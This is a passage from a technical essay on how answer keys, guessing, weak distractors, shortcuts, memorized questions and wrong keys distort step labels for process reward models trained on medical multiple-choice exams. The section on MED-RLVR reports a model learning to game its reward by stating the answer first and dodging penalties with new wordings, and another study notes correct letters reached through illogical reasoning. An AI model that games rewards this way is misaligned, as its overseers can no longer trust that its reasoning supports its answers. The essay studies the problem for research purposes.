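| 3 | 3 | 3 | 51.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 73.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 94.4% |
| 15 | 7 | 8 | 99.9% |

On a question with five options, random guessing gets at least six of 15 rollouts right 6.1% of the time and at least seven right 1.8% of the time. With three rollouts, it gets at least two right 10.4% of the time, so only a perfect score is enough to suggest more than guessing.

Requiring all three rollouts to hit mostly replaces false positives with false negatives. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps, only 4 unsound steps get a good label, but 244 sound steps get a bad one. A third of the negative labels are now false, instead of a third of the positive ones. Requiring two hits out of three mislabels 52 steps of each kind, which is fewer errors in total, though it fails the 5% test. With 15 rollouts and a threshold of seven hits, the total falls to about 10 errors. These figures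 hold only if unsound steps succeed just by guessing. An unsound step can easily pass any of these thresholds if the model corrects the error later in the rollout.

Experiments with stricter thresholds have been discouraging but not conclusive. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, researchers trained reward models on visual reasoning problems with 16 rollouts per step and tested them against human step labels. Requiring at least two hits instead of one lowered one model's error-detection score from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring three lowered it to 63.0. Soft labels did worst, at 61.5. The ranking was the same for a second model. The researchers think that stricter thresholds mislabeled sound steps in hard problems. This is plausible, since only 3.6% of the steps were labeled bad under the one-hit rule, which suggests that most steps were sound.

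However, these thresholds were too low to rule out guessing on a typical exam question. On a four-option question, blind guessing averages four correct answers in 16 rollouts, and a step would need eight to pass the 5% test. The experiment shows that raising the threshold slightly can hurt, but it didn't test a threshold chosen to rule out guessing.

The same researchers got better results by leaving out doubtful traces instead of relabeling their steps. They ranked traces by

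(p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R,

where p is the share of steps with a good label and R is the average soft label of those steps. A trace ranks highly if it has both good and bad steps and its good labels rest on many hits. Training on the top 10% of traces gave a score of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset and 62.9 for a random 10%. The second model needed 25% of the data to match its full-data score.

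### Treating the label as a count

One hit in 3 rollouts and 5 hits in 15 give the same soft label, although the second is much better evidence. We can preserve this difference by recording the number of hits and rollouts.

Suppose that before seeing any rollouts we consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After one hit in three, there's a 69% probability that the step's true success rate is below one half. After two hits it's 31%, and after three it's 6%. Seven hits in 15 are enough to rule out blind guessing at the 5% level, but they leave a 60% probability that the true rate is below one half.

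The reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* learns from such counts directly. For each step it predicts an expected success rate μ and a concentration κ, which is high when the prediction is confident. These define a beta distribution, a probability distribution over success rates from 0 to 1, with parameters α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. Training adjusts both predictions to make the observed count of K hits in N rollouts more likely, using the formula

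P(K | N) = C(N, K) · B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K rollouts from N, and B is the beta function. A confident prediction far from the observed share of hits gets a large loss, while a less confident one gets a smaller loss. An extra term in the loss discourages high confidence when μ disagrees with the observed share.

The predicted uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For a step with μ = 0.6, it is 0.22 if κ = 4 and 0.05 if κ = 99. This measure could be useful for data like MedS3's, where some labels come from 15 rollouts and others from 3. Ordinary training on soft labels weights every step equally, however many rollouts it has, while the count formula treats labels from more rollouts as stronger evidence.

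The researchers tested the method with 16 rollouts per step on visual reasoning problems, using four base models. When the reward models chose among 16 answers, average final-answer accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with reward models trained on soft labels. Some of this gain may come from the selection rule, which penalized answers with many uncertain steps. The reward models' ability to find wrong steps improved slightly for two base models, fell slightly for one and stayed the same for the other.

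Learned reliability addresses small samples but doesn't correct for guessing. If a model guesses the correct answer 20% of the time after an unsound step, more rollouts only make the reward model more confident that the success rate is 0.2. A developer could combine the two methods by setting μ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c and learning c from the counts. Then c = 0 would correspond to the chance rate, though this again assumes uniform guessing.

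### Changing the number of options

Adding options should reduce lucky guesses, and Guo and colleagues tested whether this makes training more effective. They took ten-option MMLU-Pro questions and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for choosing the keyed option and 0 otherwise, so the experiment did not score individual steps.

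Adding answer options reduced spurious success, which means reaching the keyed answer through flawed reasoning. In a sample of 400 annotated response pairs, its rate fell from 0.241 with two options to 0.095 with ten. A language model judged the answers and reasoning, and people then checked its judgments.

This reduction is smaller than we'd expect if guessing were the only cause. The chance rate fell by a factor of five, from 50% to 10%, but spurious success fell by a factor of only 2.5, from 0.241 to 0.095. If nothing else changed, uniform guessing would account for about 0.18 of the first figure and 0.04 of the second, and the remaining 0.06 or so in each would have some other cause. This estimate is rough because removing distractors can also change how easy it is to reject the remaining ones.

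The effect on accuracy depended mostly on whether the number of options in training matched the number in the test:

| Model | Options in training | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 10 options | Average over all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% | 58.8% |

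Training Qwen2-7B with ten options gave no advantage on average, even though the chance of guessing correctly was much lower. Llama-3.1-8B benefited, but its best average, 66.1%, came from training with six options. Training on a mixture of all five versions did almost as well, at 66.0%, so mixing is a reasonable choice when the test format is unknown. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, also did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options.

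Guessing may affect hard step labels more than it affected the results of this experiment. The reinforcement-learning method compared eight responses to the same question, so if guessing raised the success rate of all eight equally, the increase would cancel out on average. A hard label involves no such comparison, so nothing offsets the effect of lucky guesses.

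## How eliminating options lets unsound steps pass

The chance rate is 1/n only when the model guesses among all n options, but a line of reasoning often rules some out before it reaches an answer. Suppose the adrenal question had a fifth option, E, primary hyperaldosteronism, in which the adrenals make too much aldosterone. That disease raises blood pressure and tends to lower potassium, the opposite of what this patient has. A single step could rule out C, D and E, and a completing model that then guessed between A and B would reach the key 50% of the time instead of 20%.

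The step makes no progress on the hard part of the question, which is telling the two adrenal diseases apart. Its label improves anyway:

| If the model guesses after the step | Five options left | Two options left |
|---|---|---|
| Average soft label | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average soft label, corrected for guessing among five | 0 | 0.375 |
| Chance of a good hard label, 3 rollouts | 48.8% | 87.5% |
| Chance of a good hard label, 8 rollouts | 83.2% | 99.6% |
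| Chance of at least 7 hits in 15 rollouts | 1.8% | 69.6% |

Seven hits in 15 were enough to rule out blind guessing among five options, but random guessing between two options gets at least seven hits more often than not. Ruling that out would take 12 hits in 15, and a sound step whose rollouts succeed 80% of the time would get fewer than 12 hits 35% of the time.

A false reason for discarding an option can work as well as a true one. Step 3 of the adrenal trace correctly discards SIADH because it wouldn't raise the potassium. Suppose the step had read "SIADH raises the sodium, so C is out". SIADH actually lowers the sodium, but the step would still eliminate C. Unless the completing model corrects the mistake, its rollouts are just as likely to end on A. Discarded options also tend to stay discarded, so every later step, sound or not, starts from a choice between two options.

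Labels based on the change in success have the same problem. The contrastive score of Lee, Hong and Lee, for example, rewards a step for making the key more likely and the wrong options less likely. Suppose all five options start at a probability of 0.2 and A is the key. An elimination step that leaves A and B at 0.485 each and the others at 0.01 scores 2.9. If the next step correctly explains why dark skin points to the primary disease, and moves A to 0.90 and B to 0.07, it scores only 1.1, even though it settles the diagnosis.

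### Elimination is also good medicine

Doctors routinely make a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and look for findings that rule some of them out. Steps 3 and 4 of the adrenal trace do this correctly, so a labeling method that gave them no credit would also be wrong.

A doctor has to come up with the list of possible diagnoses, called the differential, while an exam supplies it. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were accurate on final diagnoses but worse at generating a differential. Failure rates for the differential exceeded 80% in every model, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*. The measure was strict, since any answer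 that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure. Still, exam questions leave out the part of the task that the models did worse on.

Some distractors can also be dismissed without medical knowledge. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a paper on medical questions about images, includes a procedure for repairing wrong options that are easy to spot because they use absolute terms. A model that eliminates an option because it contains "always" is relying on how exams are written rather than on the patient's condition. This is a flaw in the distractor, and a better one would force the model to rule it out on clinical grounds.

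### A formula for reaching the key through flawed reasoning

Guo and colleagues, whose option-count experiment showed that extra options reduce spurious success less than the chance rate alone would suggest, express the two causes in one formula:

Pr(keyed answer | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n.

Here n is the number of options and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of random guessing, so λ/n is the contribution of luck. In the other term, which covers answers that aren't random, s is the model's systematic preference for the key over the distractors despite the flawed reasoning. It is higher when the distractors are weak, because the model can reject them for poor reasons or for none, and lower when they are strong, because they match mistakes the model is likely to make.

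A blind guesser has λ = 1 and reaches the key 1/n of the time. A model that discards three of five options and picks at random between the other two has λ = 0 and s = 0.5. In a mixed case with five options, λ = 0.4 and s = 0.7, flawed reasoning reaches the key 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4/5 = 50% of the time. Increasing the options to ten with s unchanged only lowers this to 46%. Keeping five options and improving the distractors until s is 0.3 lowers it to 26%.

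The rate of spurious success among all responses is the share with flawed reasoning multiplied by the chance that a flawed response matches the answer key. If 40% of responses have flawed reasoning and 50% of those match the key, 20% of all responses are spurious successes.

The formula is more useful for thinking about exam design than for correcting labels. Many pairs of λ and s give the same success rate, so a developer can't recover them by counting correct answers. The formula also describes whole responses, and when applied to a step, it gives the success rate only for rollouts that continue from an unsound prefix without fixing the error.

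### Training with weak and strong distractors

To isolate the effect of distractor strength, Guo and colleagues cut ten-option MMLU-Pro questions down to the key and one distractor, so a blind guess was right half the time in every version. To choose the distractor, they had a model answer each full question eight times. They defined a distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers. If the model was wrong five times and chose option F in three of those, F had a strength of 0.6.

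They then trained models by reinforcement learning on final answers, using questions that kept the weakest distractor, the strongest or a random one. These are the accuracies on ten-option test questions when each model's own errors determined the strengths:

| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

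Llama scored 3.1 points lower and Qwen 6.8 points lower with the weakest distractor than with a random one. With the strongest distractor, they scored only 0.8 and 0.3 points higher than with a random one, or about 11 and 5 of the 1,413 test questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that very weak distractors do harm, but it does little to show that the strongest ones work better than random ones.

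It also matters which model's errors are used to measure a distractor's strength. When the researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, to pick the strongest distractors, both trained models did slightly worse than with random ones. A developer who wanted strong distractors for step labeling would therefore do best to measure their strength on the completing model.

During training with the weakest distractors, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every sampled attempt rose quickly, and responses became shorter. With the strongest distractor, or with all ten options, the share stayed lower and responses stayed longer. Guo and colleagues think the models with weak distractors were skipping detailed reasoning. That's plausible, although length is only a rough sign of how carefully a model reasons. A model also learns little from questions it always gets right, just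 as step labels carry little information when every rollout succeeds.

### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues' repair, Iterative Distractor Curation, replaces weak distractors and leaves the question and the key alone. For a four-option MedQA question, it works like this:

1. The model that is to be trained answers the original question several times, giving only a letter. Distractors that attract at least one wrong answer go into a pool, and the rest drop out.
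2. If the pool has fewer than three distractors, a second model writes new ones to fill the gaps. The first model answers the question again with the new options, and any new distractor that attracts a wrong answer joins the pool.
3. Once the pool is full, the second model writes a challenger to the weakest distractor. The challenger takes its place only if it proves stronger.
4. A separate check looks for new distractors that mean the same as the key and rejects them.
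5. After seven rounds of filling or replacing, the program picks the version with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the model gets right least often. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-32B wrote the distractors. Seven rounds on about 10,000 MedQA questions took roughly an hour and a half on eight H200 chips, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training that followed.

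The measure of strength has a weakness because it is a distractor's share of the wrong answers. A distractor that fools the model once in 100 attempts has a strength of 1 if that was the only mistake. The paper's worked example also raises doubts. It starts with a question about a heart murmur whose three distractors never fooled the model. After four successful rounds, it ends with the same three, word for word, now marked as new and effective. Either the example contains a copying mistake or a distractor can count as effective largely by chance.

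Guo and colleagues trained both models on MedQA and compared curation with the original options and with three ways of turning the questions into short-answer ones. "Stripped" means that they simply deleted the options, "filtered" that they first dropped questions that make no sense without options, and "rewritten" that a language model rephrased each question. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

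| Model and test | Untrained | Original options | Stripped | Filtered | Rewritten | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-7B** | | | | | | |
| MedQA | 47.21 | 49.25 | 48.70 | 48.00 | 48.39 | 49.80 |
| SuperGPQA (clinical) | 25.62 | 25.53 | 26.11 | 26.60 | 26.27 | 27.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 44.38 | 46.21 | 47.07 | 46.09 | 45.72 | 49.51 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.24 | 10.98 | 10.29 | 10.86 | 10.24 | 11.88 |
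| PubMedQA | 69.50 | 72.50 | 72.00 | 72.90 | 71.20 | 74.00 |
| Average | 39.39 | 40.89 | 40.83 | 40.89 | 40.36 | 42.62 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| MedQA | 59.07 | 62.14 | 65.20 | 65.04 | 64.41 | 66.14 |
| SuperGPQA (clinical) | 33.25 | 33.58 | 35.39 | 35.39 | 35.39 | 35.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 58.56 | 57.46 | 57.95 | 59.17 | 58.19 | 60.76 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.29 | 16.29 | 15.47 | 16.45 | 15.67 | 19.31 |
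| PubMedQA | 78.00 | 77.80 | 78.30 | 78.50 | 78.80 | 77.60 |
| Average | 48.63 | 49.45 | 50.46 | 50.91 | 50.49 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains from curation, 3.23 and 3.27 points, are measured against the untrained models. Compared with training on the original options, the average gains are 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. On MedQA, curation beats the original options by 4.0 points for Llama but by only 0.55 for Qwen, which is seven questions out of 1,273. It beats stripping the options by about one point for both models.

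Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, but the results don't settle whether the smaller gains are real. The scores they list for training on the original options almost exactly match those of the untrained models in the main results (47.16 and 47.21 for Qwen on MedQA, for example). The repeats therefore seem to confirm the gain over no training, but not the gain over training on the original options.

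The evidence on reasoning is more directly relevant to step labels. In 200 pairs of MedQA responses, annotated as in the option-count experiment, curation lowered the rate of spurious success from 0.260 to 0.110. These rates are shares of all responses, so part of the fall could reflect fewer correct answers to harder questions.

Making distractors more tempting risks producing one that is also correct. The second model wrote at least one distractor equivalent to the key for 222 of 5,000 MedQA questions (4.44%), such as "thiamine" when the key was "vitamin B1". The check detected these distractors, and the program replaced them.

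However, the check rejects only options that mean exactly the same as the key. A distractor for the adrenal question could read "autoimmune adrenalitis", a common cause of primary adrenal insufficiency. It should pass the check because it differs in meaning from option A, yet a doctor could defend it as an answer. Rollouts that chose it would count as misses, so sound steps would get bad labels. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

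Guo and colleagues tested curation only with rewards for final answers, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on step labels. Curation should help where a model succeeds by discarding weak options. If it lowered the success rate after an unsound step from 50% to 20%, the chance that the step would get a good hard label with three rollouts would fall from 87.5% to 48.8%. Curation could also lower the success rate after sound steps, so a developer would need to check for both kinds of error. The developer would also have to produce new traces, since steps in the old ones rule out options that no longer exist.

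### Taking the keyed option away

Replacing the keyed option with "none of the other answers" can test whether a model relies on the listed options. A model that works out the diagnosis first should choose "none" because its diagnosis is no longer listed, while one that compares the options may choose the best of those left. In the adrenal question, a model that reached A mainly by discarding C and D would probably now choose B.

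Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with a "none" option. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that "none" was now the right answer. Six models answered both versions of these questions with written reasoning, and all six were less accurate on the altered version, by 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points.

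A much larger test used Polish medical exams, which have five options per question. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, gave 21 models questions from exams including the LEK, which Polish medical graduates take, in Polish and in an English version. The models gave only an answer, as they do in MedS3's rollouts. (The drops of 28.4 and 31 points in the paper's abstract combine this test with two other changes to the questions.)

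Newer models do better. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four models from 2026 on 100 MedQA questions. Here are results from all three studies:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with "none" as the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| | o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% |
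| Lasik and colleagues, English LEK | Qwen3.5-122B | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| Afrasyab, MedQA | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 82% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 94% | 88% |
| | Grok 4.3 | 96% | 89% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 94% |

The 2026 models still chose a wrong option in 6% to 18% of the questions. They did so in about 8% to 16% of 300 MedQA questions and in 25% to 41% of 200 MedMCQA questions. These are close to best-case results, because Afrasyab warned the models in the prompt that the answer might not be listed.

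A drop in accuracy shows that a model that chose the key when it was present often answers incorrectly when it's missing. This is consistent with the model choosing the best option listed without checking that it was right. But a wrong answer on the altered question doesn't prove that the reasoning on the original was unsound, and none of these studies labeled steps.

Another possible cause is that one of the remaining options is defensible. The clinician's check in the study by Bedi and colleagues removed 32 of 100 questions, which suggests that this is common. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, looked up the 63 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong and found that the source question banks had since corrected an ambiguity in 12 of them. If two options were defensible, removing one leaves the other as a reasonable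 answer. Lasik and colleagues selected their questions with a text-matching program, so their results probably include such cases. They also moved questions that made sense without options to a different test, so the remaining questions may depend on their options more than usual.

Models can also have a bias for or against the word "none". Llama 3.3 70B's 14.1% is below the 20% expected from guessing, so it evidently avoided that option. MediPhi, a small medical model, had the opposite bias on the Polish LEK. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 61.0% when "none" became the correct answer, which put it ahead of Qwen3.5-122B at 52.8%. That lead probably reflects MediPhi's bias rather than better diagnostic ability.

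People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a study in which students' average score fell from 0.614 to 0.418 on such questions. In their own tests of 28 language models on general exam questions, adding "none" as a wrong option did little harm to accuracy, so the option's presence alone doesn't explain the drop. The wording had some effect, as GPT-4o-mini got 37.6% right when the option read "answer not found" and 47.6% when it read "none of the above".

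Tam and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a little fine-tuning on questions with "none" options, and its accuracy when "none" was the correct answer rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%, so the original drop was at least partly due to habit rather than missing knowledge. But when "none" was a wrong option, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the improvement probably came from choosing "none" more readily, whether or not it was right.

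## Shortcuts, remembered questions and wrong keys

Besides guessing or ruling options out, a model can pick the keyed option because the question's wording hints at it, because it saw the question during training, or because an answer appears in the first line of the trace. In these three cases, the written steps have little effect on which answers the rollouts reach. The key can also be wrong, and sound reasoning then counts as a failure.

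The effect of a shortcut on labels is easy to calculate. Suppose a share σ of rollouts ignore the steps and pick the key with probability g, while the rest follow the steps and reach it with probability q. The success rate after the step is

v = (1 − σ)q + σg.

Take q = 0.8 after a sound step and 0.2 after an unsound one, and let 60% of rollouts use the shortcut. The last two columns give the chance of a good hard label with three rollouts:

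| | Soft label, sound step | Soft label, unsound step | Good hard label, sound step | Good hard label, unsound step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0.80 | 0.20 | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Shortcut to the key (g = 0.95) | 0.89 | 0.65 | 99.9% | 95.7% |
| Shortcut to a distractor (g = 0.05) | 0.35 | 0.11 | 72.5% | 29.5% |

Either kind of shortcut reduces the difference between the soft labels from 0.60 to 0.24. More rollouts don't restore the difference, because the shortcut makes v itself depend much less on the step.

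### Cues in the options

Two of the four options in the adrenal question, A and B, contain the words "adrenal insufficiency". Exam writers often include a wrong option that closely resembles the right answer, so a student who hadn't read the case might narrow the choice to those two. A student who always picks the longest option would choose C and be wrong.

*MedQA-MM* measured how well models can answer using such cues, on six sets of medical questions about images. A panel of open models got 62.6% right with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% from the options alone. A guesser trained to answer from only the options, some features of their wording and the name of the dataset got 57.8% right on one set, where chance was 20%.

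The no-image result may matter more for step labels than the options-only one. If a model can usually answer from the text alone, a step that misreads a scan will often get a good label.

The researchers edited the answer options, without changing which one was correct, to find out which cues the models used. In 306 questions where the right answer was longer or more specific than the others, removing that difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Removing absolute words such as "always" from the wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and evening out details of place or direction that had set the right answer apart lowered it by 4.8 points.

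After the length edits, models chose the edited distractor 9.5 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.9 points less often. That suggests the models were following length, since a general increase in difficulty would have spread the errors more evenly. (The edits may also have made some distractors more plausible.)

A model that sees only the answer options can sometimes infer the question instead of relying on a superficial trick. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it's the only drink, or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

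To separate the two, they had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the hidden question. They counted a question as a shortcut only if the models answered correctly and the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, options-only success was 83%, but only 6% of the questions counted as shortcuts. Their audit didn't include a dedicated medical dataset, so the share of shortcuts in MedQA could be quite different.

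The distinction matters a lot for judging an exam but less for labeling steps. A rollout that infers the question from the options uses real knowledge, but it still reaches the answer in the key without relying on the steps.

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) built an exam about the Glianorex, a gland that doesn't exist, so no model could have learned the facts beforehand. In the first version of the work, *Multiple Choice Questions and Large Languages Models* (2024), GPT-4 wrote the textbook on the gland. The models tested averaged 67% on the exam, according to PromptLayer's *Can AI Fake Medical Knowledge?* (2024).

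This average doesn't separate cues in the options from hints in the question. The exam may also have been unusually easy to guess, because one language model's writing is probably more predictable to another. Still, if rollouts succeed 67% of the time whatever the prefix contains, three of them will give any step a good hard label 96% of the time, so a made-up step about the Glianorex would pass almost as often as a correct one.

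### Remembered questions

Exam questions are easy to find online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. Balepur and colleagues found copies of about 45% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a general benchmark that draws on student exams. Models got 85% of those questions right, compared with 75% of the rest.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether models were familiar with medical questions. They showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets (a set of board-preparation cases) and asked them to write each missing question. Another model judged whether each result had the same meaning as the original question. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed 9.3%.

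The models averaged 81.0% accuracy on the questions they couldn't rebuild and 88.4% on the others, which suggests that their scores didn't depend mainly on memory. Questions that a model both rebuilt and answered correctly made up at most a quarter of the total.

A model that rebuilds a question hasn't necessarily remembered it, because it can often work out a plausible question from the options. If the options are four disorders that lower blood sodium, for example, the question is probably about a patient with low sodium. Two model-based raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook associations. They found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, but the prompt had discouraged patient details, which weakens this finding as evidence against memorization.

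Two other checks also found little sign that the models had memorized the questions. The models were no better at completing 180 longer questions from their first halves when the prompt named the dataset. Among models given the same question, those that could rebuild it were no more likely to answer it correctly. The 7.4-point gap therefore probably arose because the questions that models could rebuild were easier.

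The proxy can also miss memorized questions. A model may recognize a question without being able to write it from the four options, so the 81.0% may still include remembered answers.

In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that some earlier models had memorized questions. They gave each model the first half of a question and compared its continuation with the real second half. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B reproduced some MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with over 95% of characters correct, while OpenAI's models had median similarities of 20% to 25%. A near-exact match is good evidence that the question was in a model's training data, but a poor match doesn't rule this out.

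Both groups tested questions meant for evaluation, which developers usually try to keep out of training. Step labels come mostly from training questions, which developers of medical models deliberately train on, so memory could be a much bigger problem for step labels. MedS3, for example, fine-tunes its answering model between two rounds of search. If the second round repeats questions from the first, the completing model has already trained on their answers.

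When a model has memorized the answer, sound and unsound steps both get soft labels near 1. The statistical remedies for guessing don't help, because 15 correct rollouts out of 15 pass any threshold and the correction for guessing leaves a label of 1 unchanged. Success rates before and after a step are also both near 1, so comparing them doesn't help, and Zhao and colleagues' ratio rule would mark every step good.

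### Naming the answer first

If a trace opens with "The answer is A", nearly every rollout will end on A whatever comes next, so every later step gets about the same label as the first. If A is the key, the reversed claim about ACTH gets a label near 1, and so do the sound steps around it. If the trace opens with "The answer is B" instead, a correct statement about the patient's potassium gets a label near 0.

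Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, watched a model develop this habit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, by reinforcement learning on MedQA's training questions. The model had to put its reasoning and its answer in separately marked parts of the response. It earned 1 point for the keyed letter, 0 for any other letter and −1 for breaking the format. Nothing in the reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe six stages:

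1. The model ignores the format and gives short, unstructured responses.
2. It follows the format but is wordy.
3. It reasons more concisely.
4. It becomes a "direct answer hacker". It opens its reasoning with a line such as "The correct answer is C", explains afterwards and writes far less.
5. It moves its step-by-step reasoning in front of the marked part, where the format doesn't call for any.
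6. It moves the reasoning back and keeps it brief, but still gives the answer away early on some questions.

When the researchers penalized early answers, the model used other wordings that revealed the answer just as soon. When they penalized wrong answers instead, the model gave the answer away more often and became slightly less accurate. They saw similar patterns in a model with 7 billion parameters and suspect that more capable models would be less prone to them.

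The problem was not visible in the exam scores. The model scored about the same on MedQA as one trained to output answers directly, and about 8 points higher on health questions from MMLU-Pro.

One printed example shows that the reasoning could be weak even before the fourth stage. For a 65-year-old man with chest pain and a history of asthma, the model recommends aspirin, clopidogrel and beta-blockers, which can narrow the airways in people with asthma. It then rejects propranolol, the only beta-blocker among the options, without mentioning asthma. Rollouts from the first recommendation would probably end on clopidogrel, since clopidogrel is already in that sentence. If clopidogrel is the answer in the key, the careless advice about beta-blockers gets a good label.

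Doctors often recognize a disease before they can list their reasons, and the reasons may still be sound, so an early answer isn't a fault in itself. But the answer key can't be used to grade reasons that come after the answer is settled, because the outcome no longer depends on them.

Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) report a related problem in *Gazal-R1*. While training a much larger model, with 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice medical questions, they saw it reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. They don't say how often their model did this, and the percentages they cite come from other studies.

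Adly and colleagues used rewards for accuracy, format, length and repetition, none of which checks whether a medical statement is true. They suggest process reward models as a remedy, which could work if doctors supplied the labels. A process reward model trained on labels from the same answer keys would learn to reward much of the same reasoning.

### Wrong and ambiguous keys

A wrong key does more damage per question than a shortcut, because it can reverse the labels. Suppose the adrenal question's key had been recorded as B, secondary adrenal insufficiency. The table below shows the eight rollouts from each prefix used earlier, assuming that every rollout that did not end on A ended on B. The last two columns use Zhao and colleagues' ratio rule with a threshold of 0.8.

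| Prefix ends with | Rollouts ending on A / B | Soft label, key A | Soft label, key B | Ratio rule, key A | Ratio rule, key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 6 / 2 | | | | |
| Step 1: lack of cortisol and aldosterone | 7 / 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | Good | Bad |
| Step 2: reversed claim about ACTH | 4 / 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | Bad | Good |
| Step 3: SIADH ruled out | 5 / 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | Good | Bad |
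| Step 4: hypothyroidism ruled out | 7 / 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | Good | Bad |
| Step 5: answer A | 8 / 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | Good | Bad |

The rule again marks the false step as the only bad one when the key is correct, but as the only good one when the key is wrong. Low ACTH does point to the secondary form, so the false claim makes rollouts more likely to reach B. With the wrong key, ordinary hard labels would mark the first four steps good and only the correct conclusion bad.

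A wrong key affects every trace for its question. Hypothetically, if 2% of MedQA's English training questions had wrong keys, about 200 questions would be affected. If each question had 16 traces of five steps, about 16,000 step labels would be in doubt.

Reviews have found many faults in the questions. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practicing physician checked samples from several medical datasets. One MedQA question depended on a missing ECG, and a MedMCQA question about the blade angle for cleaning teeth had lost the text of its options, leaving only the letters A to D. A program can still compare a rollout's letter with the key for such questions, so it will produce labels without any warning.

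*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a more systematic review of MedQA's US questions. Expert reviewers looked for missing information, wrong keys and ambiguity. They judged whether information was missing before they saw the key, so that knowing the answer wouldn't make the question seem complete. Their agreement about wrong keys was 90.5% on questions that Google's Med-Gemini model had answered correctly. It was 80.8% on questions the model had missed, where a wrong key could mean that the model's answer was right.

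Disagreement was much greater in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which used 319 MedQA questions chosen so that GPT-4 had missed 80% of them. A medical resident agreed with the key 52.0% of the time, and a group of mostly UK-based general practitioners agreed about 54% of the time. These figures don't show that nearly half of the keys were wrong, because the questions were hard and came from a US exam, and the doctors could have made mistakes. But a developer who asked one doctor to check the keys of hard questions would evidently get many disputes.

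The largest recent audit relied on a language model. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 answer 612 questions and then judge their keys, without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. These are the objections that survived:

| Questions | Audited | Objections upheld | Key wrong or outdated | Another answer defensible, or question flawed |
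|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models correct | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 19 | 46 |

These questions came from four datasets, and only 12 of the 107 that every model missed were from MedQA. No clinician confirmed the objections. In one of the 107, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the keyed answer was to check the pulse.

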